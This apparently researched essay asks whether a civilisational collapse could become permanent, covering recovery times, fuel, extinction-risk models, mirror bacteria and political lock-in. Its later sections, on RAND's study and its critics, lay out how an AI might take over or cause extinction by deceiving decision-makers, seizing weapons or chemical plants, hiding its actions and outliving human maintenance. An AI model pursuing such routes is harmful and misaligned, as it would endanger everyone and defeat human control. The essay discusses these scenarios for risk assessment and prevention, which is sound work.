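The industrial revolution happened only once, in Britain, and spread from there. This could mean that it needed a rare combination of conditions. It could also mean very little, because the eighteenth-century world was so well connected that industry would spread from the first country to succeed before others could develop it independently. Rodriguez describes two earlier societies that some historians think came close to industrialising. The Roman Empire had growing coal production, long-distance trade and property rights. China under the Northern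 Song dynasty, between 960 and 1127, had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its registered households grew from 6.2 million to 17.5 million in 121 years. If only bad luck stopped these two societies, survivors of a catastrophe would probably industrialise again fairly soon. But it might take them a very long time if Rome and China both lacked something that only Britain had, perhaps its combination of cheap coal and high wages. Economic historians disagree about which explanation is right, and one industrial revolution is too little evidence to settle the question.

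William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is encouraged that most of the world followed Britain into industry in less than two hundred years. This suggests to him that farming societies can generally industrialize once the knowledge exists. But latecomers could buy machines from countries that already made them. Jehn (2024) compares how long it took workers to move out of farming. The first industrial countries took about 500 years, counting the slow build-up from around 1500. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that others had already developed. Jehn therefore uses the 500-year figure for a world after collapse. Survivors with good libraries might take somewhere between 50 and 500 years.

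### Coal and oil

In 2002, Bostrom raised the best-known doubt about whether survivors could industrialise again. People have already extracted much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. Most mined metal is still in use or lying around as scrap, but burned coal is gone. A later civilisation would have to start with deeper or poorer deposits, and might need industrial machinery to reach the fuel required to build that machinery.

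Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for survivors to rebuild. Her main evidence is North Antelope Rochelle, an American mine that is the largest in the world. Miners took about 100 million tons of coal from it in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. It is also a surface mine, so miners can reach the coal without digging deep shafts.

The example shows that a lot of coal still lies near the surface in at least one place. It is weaker evidence of how fast people with picks and carts could dig it out, because the mine's output depends on enormous machines that strip away the soil and rock above the seam. The survivors would also have to live near such a place or be able to haul coal from it. An assessor needs to know how much coal people could extract with the tools of about 1750, and where it lies. Figures for the world's total reserves would not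 help much, since they include deposits that only modern equipment can reach.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. It burns hotter and pollutes less, and new trees can replace the ones people cut, but making it takes a great deal of forest. Windmills, water wheels and dams could generate electricity. For vehicles, survivors could distil alcohol from crops or wood, which would take an immense amount of land, or fit them with wood gasifiers, as many Europeans did when oil ran short during the world wars. It would be difficult to produce enough energy in these ways. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, less than the roughly 90,000 that the average American's way of life takes. Survivors would also need very large amounts of heat to make the steel, brick and cement for new dams and turbines.

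Scarce fuel therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than prevent it, though the evidence for this is weak. Repeated collapses would be a bigger obstacle. Rodriguez expects there to be enough resources for one recovery, or even a few, but is much less sure there would be enough for many.

### What past recoveries show

The broadest evidence on how populations recover comes from archaeology. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the last 30,000 years. More people leave more datable remains, so the number of dates from a period is a rough guide to its population. According to Jehn's summary, every region went through repeated declines, most recoveries took between 100 and 500 years, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines tended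 to recover faster, which Jehn takes as a warning because modern civilisation has had little practice at recovering.

People most often cite the Black Death, which killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans in the fourteenth century. If no further epidemic strikes, a population growing by 0.5% a year recovers from a 23% loss in about 50 years and a 60% loss in about 180. Recovering from a 99% loss would take about 920 years at that rate, or about 230 at 2% a year. Some historians credit the plague with making survivors richer, since each had more land and could demand higher wages, and even with preparing the way for industry. Gregory Clark, an economic historian whom Rodriguez cites, found that wages, rents and returns on capital returned to their earlier trends within a century.

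Europe's recovery from the plague is good evidence that a population can regain its numbers after losing up to 60% of its people. But the survivors kept their fields, tools, towns and books, so their recovery is hardly evidence about whether people can rebuild a technology they have lost.

Regional collapses are also weaker evidence because people outside the region can help it recover. They still have seed, livestock, skilled workers and books, and can bring them in. They can also move in themselves, so an archaeologist counting remains may record a recovery when the original population never came back. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no outsiders to do any of this. As Rodriguez points out, many past societies collapsed and never recovered. Humanity survived those collapses because other societies remained intact.

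However, a global catastrophe might not ruin every region equally. If Australia kept its steelworks and universities through a nuclear winter, the rest of the world could learn from a working industrial society, and the regional cases would be much better evidence about whether survivors could rebuild. Recovery may depend more on how many places keep their industry than on how many people die.

Survivors might also rebuild a society that soon collapses again. *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection of studies of collapsed and resilient societies, includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk. In another chapter, Luke Kemp traces fragility to inequality and to elites who extract wealth from everyone else. If Kemp is right, survivors who inherit the old institutions may also inherit their weaknesses. This complicates the most optimistic estimates of recovery time,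 which assume that surviving institutions only help.

### How long it might take

Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a rich industrial society would take 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to reach settled farming, about 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and about 500 more to reach a rich industrial one. The 2,500-year figure comes from a study of 23 historical societies and is the best supported. He calls all the figures very rough, and they estimate how long recovery would take under good conditions, not how likely it is. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely and any recovery beyond that is quite uncertain.

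Rodriguez also assumes the worst case, in which survivors go back to hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows. Her central guess is that industry would then take 10,000 years to return if people had no help from the past. She also estimates how much each leftover or shortage would speed up or slow down recovery, where a factor of 2 means that recovery goes twice as fast.

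| What differs the second time | Factor |
|---|---|
| Less coal and ore, but more scrap and machinery | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by each product gives her best-case range of about 100 to 3,700 years. Starting instead from a pessimistic 90,000 years gives about 1,000 to 33,000 years.

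Most of the speed comes from Rodriguez's estimate for institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the product runs from about 0.5 to 9, and the best-case range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Someone who doubts that habits like scientific method and honest courts would outlast a collapse should therefore expect recovery to take thousands of years, even if every library survived.

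Rodriguez has since become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for far longer than any of these periods.

### Degrees of recoverability

Some critics reject the division into recoverable and unrecoverable collapses. They argue that no collapse guarantees recovery or rules it out. Every setback delays humanity, and something else may kill everyone during the delay. A "permanent" collapse is then only one in which extinction happens before recovery. On this view, a financial crisis and a nuclear war differ in how much they raise the chance of early extinction, and no natural threshold separates them.

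A simple model shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that humanity goes extinct in any one year, and T the number of years that recovery takes. Survivors get through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years in a row with a probability very close to exp(−hT). So the chance that extinction comes first is

1 − exp(−hT)

The best available evidence for h is how long humans have already lasted. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. Applying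 the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives the 1 in 870,000 already mentioned. The table combines these three rates with recovery times of 1,000, 5,000 (Jehn's figure) and 10,000 years.

| Recovery time | h = 1 in 14,000 | h = 1 in 87,000 | h = 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 6.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 years | 30% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 years | 51% | 10.9% | 1.1% |

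The rates are upper limits on natural risk, so natural disasters alone should not raise h above them. They also apply fairly well to survivors of a collapse, because the people whose survival record they are based on were also few and had only simple tools. But they cover only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Leftover weapons, a damaged climate or an engineered disease could raise h well above any of them.

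The yearly risk h can also change over time, in which case the sum of the yearly risks replaces hT. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year for the first century and 1 in 87,000 a year for the next 9,900 years, the sum is about 0.21 and the chance of extinction before recovery is 19%. Almost half of that risk falls in the first century.

Recovery time is uncertain too. If survivors have the same small chance of recovering every year, and T is the average wait, the chance that extinction comes first is hT / (1 + hT), where h is the yearly risk of extinction. With an average wait of 10,000 years and a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, this gives 42%, compared with 51% if recovery always takes 10,000 years. The chance is lower because survivors sometimes recover early and avoid most of the danger. The remaining 58% matches the chance of recovery that Rodriguez gives for this case.

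The critics are right that these results form a continuous range. On the expected-value definition, if recovery restores all value and failure to recover leaves none, the fraction of value lost equals the chance that extinction comes before recovery. With Greaves's lower threshold of 50%, only one cell in the table counts as an existential catastrophe. It passes by one percentage point, and a 51% loss is not much different from a 49% loss.

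They are also right that the labels can mislead people who are choosing what to work on. If h is 1 in 87,000, a 10% chance of a collapse that takes 10,000 years to repair carries about a 1.1% chance of ending humanity. That is more than twice the risk from a threat with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone at once, yet an official who set "recoverable" disasters aside would put the second threat first.

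But cases within a continuous range can still be very different. By the same formula, a recession that delayed the world by ten years would add about 1 in 8,700 to the chance of extinction, while a 10,000-year collapse would add about 1 in 9. Separate words for such cases are useful, as long as people remember that "recoverable" means "likely to recover" and give a number where they can.

A recovered civilisation may also collapse again. If each recovery takes 10,000 years and the risk of extinction is 1 in 87,000 per year, five collapses in a row bring the total risk to about 44%. This estimate doesn't account for the coal burned during each recovery. A society that has only just regained nuclear weapons may not keep what it has rebuilt.

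### Treating our ancestors' recovery as a guarantee

Humanity's past recoveries from ice ages, plagues and the fall of empires are weak evidence that it would recover again, though people often cite them. Everyone alive descends from people who recovered, and this would be true however rare recovery was.

If 1,000 isolated populations collapse and only 1% rebuild, historians in all ten surviving populations will find that their ancestors recovered. If 90% rebuild, historians in 900 populations will find the same thing. A historian in any of them cannot tell from her own ancestry whether the recovery rate was 1% or 90%. She would also have to find and count the remains of the populations that failed.

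The human past can still be evidence despite this bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the bias distorts their estimate of natural extinction risk, and found that it probably has little effect. If the yearly risk had been very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, so they would have a short past, whereas humans have a long one. In the simplest of their models, correcting for the bias raises the upper limit on the risk by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if science was very unlikely to appear much sooner than it did, which they consider implausible.

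Their result, however, is only about survival, not rebuilding. People lived without farming for more than nine tenths of those 200,000 years, and without industry for all but the last few centuries. The same record that makes early extinction look unlikely also shows that humans can survive for a very long time without building a civilisation.

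## Finding what could make the loss permanent

Survivors of a collapse might need thousands of years to rebuild. Their loss becomes permanent if something keeps vital resources (breathable air, water, food, tolerable temperatures, and the land and energy that supply them) out of reach for longer than they can last. That can happen in four ways:

- People exhaust a stock that does not renew itself.
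- A hazard sustains itself in the places where people would live or farm.
- A human regime controls access to the resource and nobody can remove it, which is political lock-in.
- A rival more capable than humans holds the resource and defends it.

What survivors can do differs from one to the next, and so does the effect of waiting.

### Exhausted stocks

An exhausted stock is the least dangerous of the four, because nothing works against people's efforts to cope with the shortage. They can use less, move, recycle what earlier generations left or find a substitute, as they would have to do for coal and oil. A catastrophe also cuts demand. Suppose an aquifer holds 1,000 units of water, gains 10 a year from rain and loses 50 a year to farmers' pumps. It will run dry in 25 years. If nine in ten farmers die and the rest pump a total of 5 units a year, it will start to refill.

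Forests, fish and much groundwater renew themselves over time. Soil forms so slowly that eroded land may stay poor for many generations. Mineral deposits do not renew, but waiting does not deplete them, and survivors keep whatever they learn in the meantime. Exhausting a resource makes a loss permanent only if people can neither do without the resource nor replace it. Food, water and air have no substitutes, but sunlight, rain and plants keep supplying them. Exhaustion is therefore more likely to limit industry than to kill everyone.

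### Hazards that sustain themselves

Soot from a nuclear war eventually falls out of the sky, whatever people do, but a living organism can go on multiplying. The clearest example of a hazard that might be permanent is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries argued in *Science* against creating one, and many of them also published a 299-page technical report. Several had previously hoped to create mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and the group thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could.

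The natural enemies of bacteria recognise and digest them largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape most of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, give reasons this advantage could last. Other species would come under pressure to adapt only once mirror bacteria were common. If people released a predator that ate only mirror bacteria, its numbers would crash as its prey grew scarce, and some of the prey would survive, so it might clear a confined area but not an open one. Disinfection could protect small areas, but only if people kept repeating it indefinitely. They conclude that an escape that took hold could plausibly be irreversible, and that each new place the bacteria reached would add to the danger.

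Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who warned that contaminated areas "could become irreversibly uninhabitable" and that farming would suffer. If he is right, people who escaped infection could still lose the land that feeds them.

These conclusions are much less certain than they may sound. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that supports discussion of the risks. The fund also requested the 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), where opinions varied. Individual participants said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, that natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism, and that it was an open question whether one could survive in the wild. The argument that people could not remove an established population is stronger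 than the argument that it would kill everybody.

### Political lock-in

Under political lock-in, the resource is intact but other people control it. The standard example is a world dictatorship like the ones Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined. Its subjects can revolt, bargain, or wait for the rulers to die or fall out. Past tyrannies have ended in these ways or because outsiders defeated them. But a world regime would have no outsiders.

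Given enough time, a regime's subjects are likely to overthrow it, as long as the yearly chance of overthrow does not shrink too fast. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. Suppose instead that improving surveillance halves the yearly chance every 20 years. The yearly chances then add up to only about 0.29 over all time, so the chance that the regime ever falls is 1 − exp(−0.29), or about 25%. If it survives its first century, the chance that it ever falls after that is below 1%.

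No regime has ever ruled the whole world, so these rates are only illustrations. A human regime would normally need people to farm, build and police, which gives it a reason to feed them. Lock-in is therefore a greater threat to humanity's potential than to its survival, though the threat to survival would grow if machines did the work.

### A rival that stays

A more capable agent could keep people away from land or energy far more effectively than bacteria could, whatever its reason for wanting these resources. It could search for people in hiding, as any deliberate killer can, and it could block each way around a shortage as survivors found it. It may also have no use for human labour.

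Survivors could hide, live on whatever the rival had not taken, bargain with it or try to disable it. All of these would probably become harder over time if the rival kept gaining land, machines and knowledge while the survivors struggled to feed themselves. But the survivors' chances could improve if the rival's equipment wore out and the rival could not repair it. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the rival can maintain itself without people, as well as how strong it is at the start.

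### Whether people can learn from accidents

Some people treat a more capable rival as a special case because humanity would not get a second try. With ordinary technologies, they argue, people learn from accidents and do better. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, agrees that learning from accidents has mostly worked. Asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change have been hard to deal with, but he thinks that for each such case there are thousands of inventions whose early problems institutions largely overcame. For example, countries responded to the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol.

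But mirror bacteria, a technology with no goals, might not allow a second try either. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because afterward it might be impossible to prevent the harm. They expect few reliable warning signs, so governments could not count on adjusting their rules as they went along.

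Suppose 50 laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape every year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If an ordinary germ escapes, people can end the outbreak, find the cause and make the next escape less likely. But if nobody can remove the organism, the first escape to take hold does permanent damage that better procedures can't undo. Similar accidents do happen. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed someone to a high-risk pathogen. Most were accidents, and the true number is probably higher.

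People can also learn from accidents with AI, as long as the system that fails is too weak to take control. But those lessons might not apply to a stronger system, especially one that can hide what it is doing. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, extinction would require, among other things, a failure of humanity's ability to learn and respond. Whether people can learn from a failure depends on whether they can still act after it, and some failures with no agent behind them would also leave people unable to act.

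### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen argues that dangerous knowledge is a deeper problem than a rogue machine. He writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), systems that can outperform humans at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it, and that is cheap and easy enough for many people to make and use. He states Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) as the claim that such a recipe exists.

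Nobody knows of such a recipe yet. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses, mirror bacteria and nuclear weapons simple enough for small groups to build. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed such simple bombs were possible, though the nuclear material for them is still hard to get. Some people would want to use a recipe if they had one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks had limited success, but an ASI could supply the skill that such groups have lacked.

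Nielsen's argument rests on the claim that people cannot separate useful understanding from harmful understanding. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A company may train its own system to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and others will want systems without those limits, and people can remove the limits from downloadable models. Nielsen does not deny that an ASI could escape control. He objects that people who find this implausible dismiss the whole risk, while people who fear it work on making AI controllable. That work also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

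Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will deal with smaller problems first and improve as the technology does. He agrees that this will work for a while, but it assumes that AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Experts can badly misjudge a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. In a postscript, Nielsen concedes that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if they had imagined individuals with a thousand times as much destructive power, yet law and democracy developed. He still considers it foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough this time.

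This is a good argument about how a catastrophe might begin, but it gives less reason to think one would be permanent. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand that includes disasters killing hundreds of millions of people. His examples also have very different aftermaths. A nuclear war provoked by a small group would be temporary, and mirror bacteria might persist but would have no goals. Only an AI that had taken control would remain as an opponent. A cult that killed nearly everyone would probably lose most of its own members too.

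Knowledge could still make the loss permanent indirectly, if every civilisation that recovers finds the same recipe and destroys itself again. Bostrom counts such endless collapse and recovery as permanent stagnation. The obvious defence is a single power that watches everyone, but that brings back the danger of lock-in. Nielsen prefers to strengthen institutions and defensive technology outside the AI companies, though he admits he sees no complete solution.

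### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, a team at RAND examined whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. A single convincing scenario would refute it. The team did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

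They examined three means of extinction. For nuclear weapons, they considered a government giving AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI taking control of the weapons without permission. They judged that some people would most likely survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

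They considered pathogens more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of diseases that came close to killing everyone it infected. Communities that isolated themselves would be the obstacle. An AI would have to infect them or destroy them by other means while the power stations and data centres it relied on were failing for lack of staff. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

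The third means was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. The Sociable quotes the report describing the use of these gases as "a true extinction threat" that could falsify the hypothesis, although the team found it unclear how AI would contribute.

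By the team's reckoning, an AI would need all four of the following to succeed:

- It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

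Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident and each would be immensely hard to carry out. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

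The study gives good reasons to doubt that a single attack would kill everyone. But its strongest case for extinction involves a gas that would keep heating the planet for centuries after its release, and its case for pathogens depends on an AI surviving to eliminate isolated communities. RAND also considered combinations of attacks and warned that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

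### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND examined the wrong first step, because an AI need not kill everyone to take power. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI might also use propaganda or hired help. Once in control, it could cause extinction, if it wanted to, "by any means and over any timespan". A comment below the post adds that it would have billions of years to do so.

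The Observatory also points out that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would use only these three means. A reader replied in the comments that critics should name another means, and that loss of control is a different question from the one RAND asked. The reader is right about the second point, but an estimate of the chance of extinction could be much too low if it leaves out loss of control.

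The bombing of Rotterdam shows that a population may give up long before most of it is dead. It is limited evidence about AI, because it came during an invasion of the whole country, and surrender gave the Dutch a realistic hope of surviving. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators deported about three quarters of the country's Jews, and nearly all of them were murdered, while most other Dutch people survived. Control made mass murder far easier, but the occupiers' aims determined whom they killed. Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945, but nobody could do the same for a world under AI control.

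Unlimited time makes extinction easier for an AI to achieve, but doesn't give it a reason to try. Suppose that an AI in control has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing something that kills everyone. People then have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. If the yearly chance soon falls to zero because the AI reliably protects people, the length of its rule no longer matters. So the Observatory has shown that RAND's practical obstacles would matter much less after a takeover, and RAND's first condition, the objective of causing extinction, would matter more. But that condition is too narrow for an AI that stays in control, because it could kill people by taking the land they live on, without ever having adopted their extinction as a goal.

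### Which protections work

Food stocks and refuges let people wait out a hazard. A shelter with ten years of food would carry its occupants past the worst harvests after a nuclear war. But if a hazard persisted outside, a shelter would have to produce its own food behind barriers that never fail. If each shelter had a 1% chance of a fatal breach every year, on average fewer than one in 100 shelters would last 500 years. A shelter could still save people if they used the time to find a cure or a way to live with the hazard. Kalra and colleagues advise American officials to treat countermeasures and resilience against mirror life as limited backups to prevention.

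Preventing lock-in depends on keeping power divided before any one group can take all of it. The restraint that scientists have called for on mirror bacteria also depends on cooperation, and a commentary in Think Global Health argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy.

RAND's conditions show where people could stop a rival AI. People can keep weapons and chemical plants out of its control, watch for deception, and keep it dependent on human maintenance, but they have to do all of this before a takeover. Vermeer's other measures would also be much less useful afterwards, since an AI in control could rebuild an arsenal or switch off the monitoring.

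| What remains | Does waiting help survivors? | Protections that help | Protections that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a passing disaster | Yes | Food stocks, refuges, seeds and books | None of these fails in principle |
| An exhausted stock | Yes if it renews itself; otherwise no effect | Saving, recycling, substitutes | Waiting for minerals to return |
| A self-sustaining hazard | Only if they find a remedy or it weakens | Never creating it; removing it before it spreads | Food stocks; shelters that need outside supplies |
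| A locked-in regime | Yes, unless the chance of overthrow shrinks too fast | Divided power; independent states | Food stocks that the regime can seize |
| A rival that defends the resource | Probably not, unless it breaks down | Preventing takeover; keeping it dependent on people | Refuges it can find; food stocks it can seize or outlast |

### Testing a single blow

A disaster or attack that leaves survivors can still lead to extinction if something keeps killing them faster than their numbers can grow. The usual mistake is to work out how many people the event would kill, find that some survive, and stop there. Suppose that the 800,000 people left alive by the disease would normally grow in number by 1% a year. If the disease disappears, there will be about 2.2 million of them after a century. If something remains that kills an extra 5% of them each year, a far smaller loss than the initial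 99.99%, their numbers will instead shrink by 4% a year, leaving about 13,500 after a century and fewer than four after three centuries.

A hazard that persists does not necessarily prevent recovery, though. People lived with smallpox for many centuries and still became more numerous. In the example, a hazard that killed an extra 0.5% a year would slow the survivors' growth without stopping it. An assessor has to estimate whether the deaths and lost births the hazard causes each year would exceed the survivors' natural growth, and whether that would continue as they learned to avoid it. If the hazard is a rival, the estimate also has to allow for the rival learning.

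## Checking what competition has done to weaker competitors

The ecological principle that a better competitor drives out a worse one applies to rivals that live in exactly the same way. Species and peoples whose needs overlapped less have had very different fates. This weakens a common argument that humans will go extinct because, in nature, the worse competitor dies out when a better one arrives.

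### Complete competitors

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) stated the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It applies to two populations that do not interbreed, share a territory and occupy the same niche, meaning they make their living in precisely the same way. Hardin argued that if one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other completely.

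He compared this to an odd bank with two depositors, one earning 2% a year and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing from each in proportion to his balance. The depositor with the lower rate eventually ends up with nothing. But if they start with equal sums, the one with the higher rate needs about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money. With rates of 2% and 3%, it takes about 470 years.

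Laboratory experiments fit the principle, but they don't let anyone predict the winner. In experiments that ran for more than a decade, Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park kept conditions as constant as he could.

Outside the laboratory, many similar species live together. Dozens of species of plankton share the same patch of sea and the same few minerals. Hardin did not think such cases could refute the principle, because an ecologist who believes it will look for a difference between the niches and probably find one. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which people can test only as part of a larger theory. Simha (2022) points out that ecologists then have to find a difference to explain every case of coexistence, and traces Hardin's reasoning to the mainstream economics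 of his day. So ecologists cannot use the principle to predict that a weaker rival will die out until someone has shown that the two species need the same things in the same way.

### Partial overlap

For rivals that overlap only partly, ecologists use a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. In the notation of the University of South Carolina's *Models in which two populations interact* (2011), they are:

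dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (K1 − N1 − αN2) / K1

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (K2 − N2 − βN1) / K2

- N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations. Here population 1 is the weaker competitor and population 2 the stronger.
- dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the rates at which those sizes change over time, t.
- r1 and r2 are the rates at which each population grows when it is small and has the place to itself.
- K1 and K2 are the carrying capacities, the largest number of each that the place could support without the other.
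- α is the effect of one member of population 2 on population 1. If α is 0.6, each extra member of population 2 leaves room for 0.6 fewer members of population 1.
- β is the effect of one member of population 1 on population 2.

For example, both carrying capacities could be 100, with α at 1.2 and β at 0.5. When the stronger population has reached 100 and only a few of the weaker are left, the bracket in the first equation is about 100 − 1.2 × 100, or −20. The weaker population therefore keeps shrinking until it dies out, though this can be slow. If it would grow by 2% a year without the stronger one, it now shrinks by 0.4% a year and takes about 173 years to halve.

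Now lower α to 0.6 and leave everything else alone. The bracket becomes 100 − 60, or 40, so a small remnant of the weaker population grows. Both populations stop changing when

N1 = (K1 − αK2) / (1 − αβ) = 40 / 0.7, or about 57

N2 = (K2 − βK1) / (1 − αβ) = 50 / 0.7, or about 71

Population 2 is still the stronger of the two, and its presence costs population 1 nearly half its numbers, but both last. What changed was how far the stronger population's needs cut into those of the weaker. Lecture slides from UNBC, a Canadian university, list four possible outcomes, which look like this when the carrying capacities are equal:

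| | α below 1 | α above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Both survive | Population 1 dies out |
| β above 1 | Population 2 dies out | One dies out, depending on the starting numbers |

This table does not include the growth rates r1 and r2. A rival that multiplies faster reaches the outcome sooner, but in three of the four cells its speed does not change the outcome.

The stronger population's eventual size affects whether the weaker one survives. If α stays at 0.6 and the stronger population finds a way to support 150 of its members on the same land, the weaker one falls from 57 to 14. At 200 the weaker one dies out, because 0.6 × 200 is more than 100. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives the general rule that, for both species to persist, each must be able to increase from low numbers while the other is at the size it would reach alone. For the weaker side, this means that αK2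 must be less than K1. An assessor should therefore ask how much of what the weaker party needs the stronger one would take once it had grown as large as it could. Knowing that one party is superior doesn't answer this, because a rival with no overlapping needs has an α of zero and could grow without limit without reducing the weaker party.

The equations also treat α, β and the carrying capacities as constant, which would be a bad assumption for a rival that learns. They leave out migration, killing for reasons other than competition, and the possibility that the stronger side chooses to take less than it could.

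### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the example closest to humans. They lived in Europe and western Asia and hunted much the same animals as the *Homo sapiens* who arrived from Africa. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with *Homo sapiens* in Europe for perhaps 2,600 to 5,400 years.

Several researchers have modelled competition as the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki adapted the Lotka-Volterra equations so that a population's culture affected how well it competed. In their model, a small group of modern humans could replace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural advantage was big enough. In 2020 Axel Timmermann simulated both groups on a map of Eurasia with a changing climate. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at about the right time only when *Homo sapiens* was much better at exploiting food.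 Interbreeding and abrupt climate change made less difference.

Other models don't assume that *Homo sapiens* had any advantage. Oren Kolodny and Feldman showed in 2017 that if the two species were equally capable and groups died out at random, steady migration from Africa would still have led to replacement, because only *Homo sapiens* kept gaining newcomers. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues left *Homo sapiens* out of their model. They simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 with inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a thin population, and random swings in births and deaths. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. All three factors together could have wiped out populations of every size they tried within 10,000 years.

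Interbreeding might also have been enough to make Neanderthals disappear as a separate population. Andrea Amadei and colleagues calculated in 2025 that repeated small arrivals of modern humans could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. For example, if incomers replaced 0.5% of a population's genes each generation, less than 1% of the original genes would remain after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. Most people outside Africa today carry 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, so Neanderthals left descendants and are not extinct in the sense that matters for humanity.

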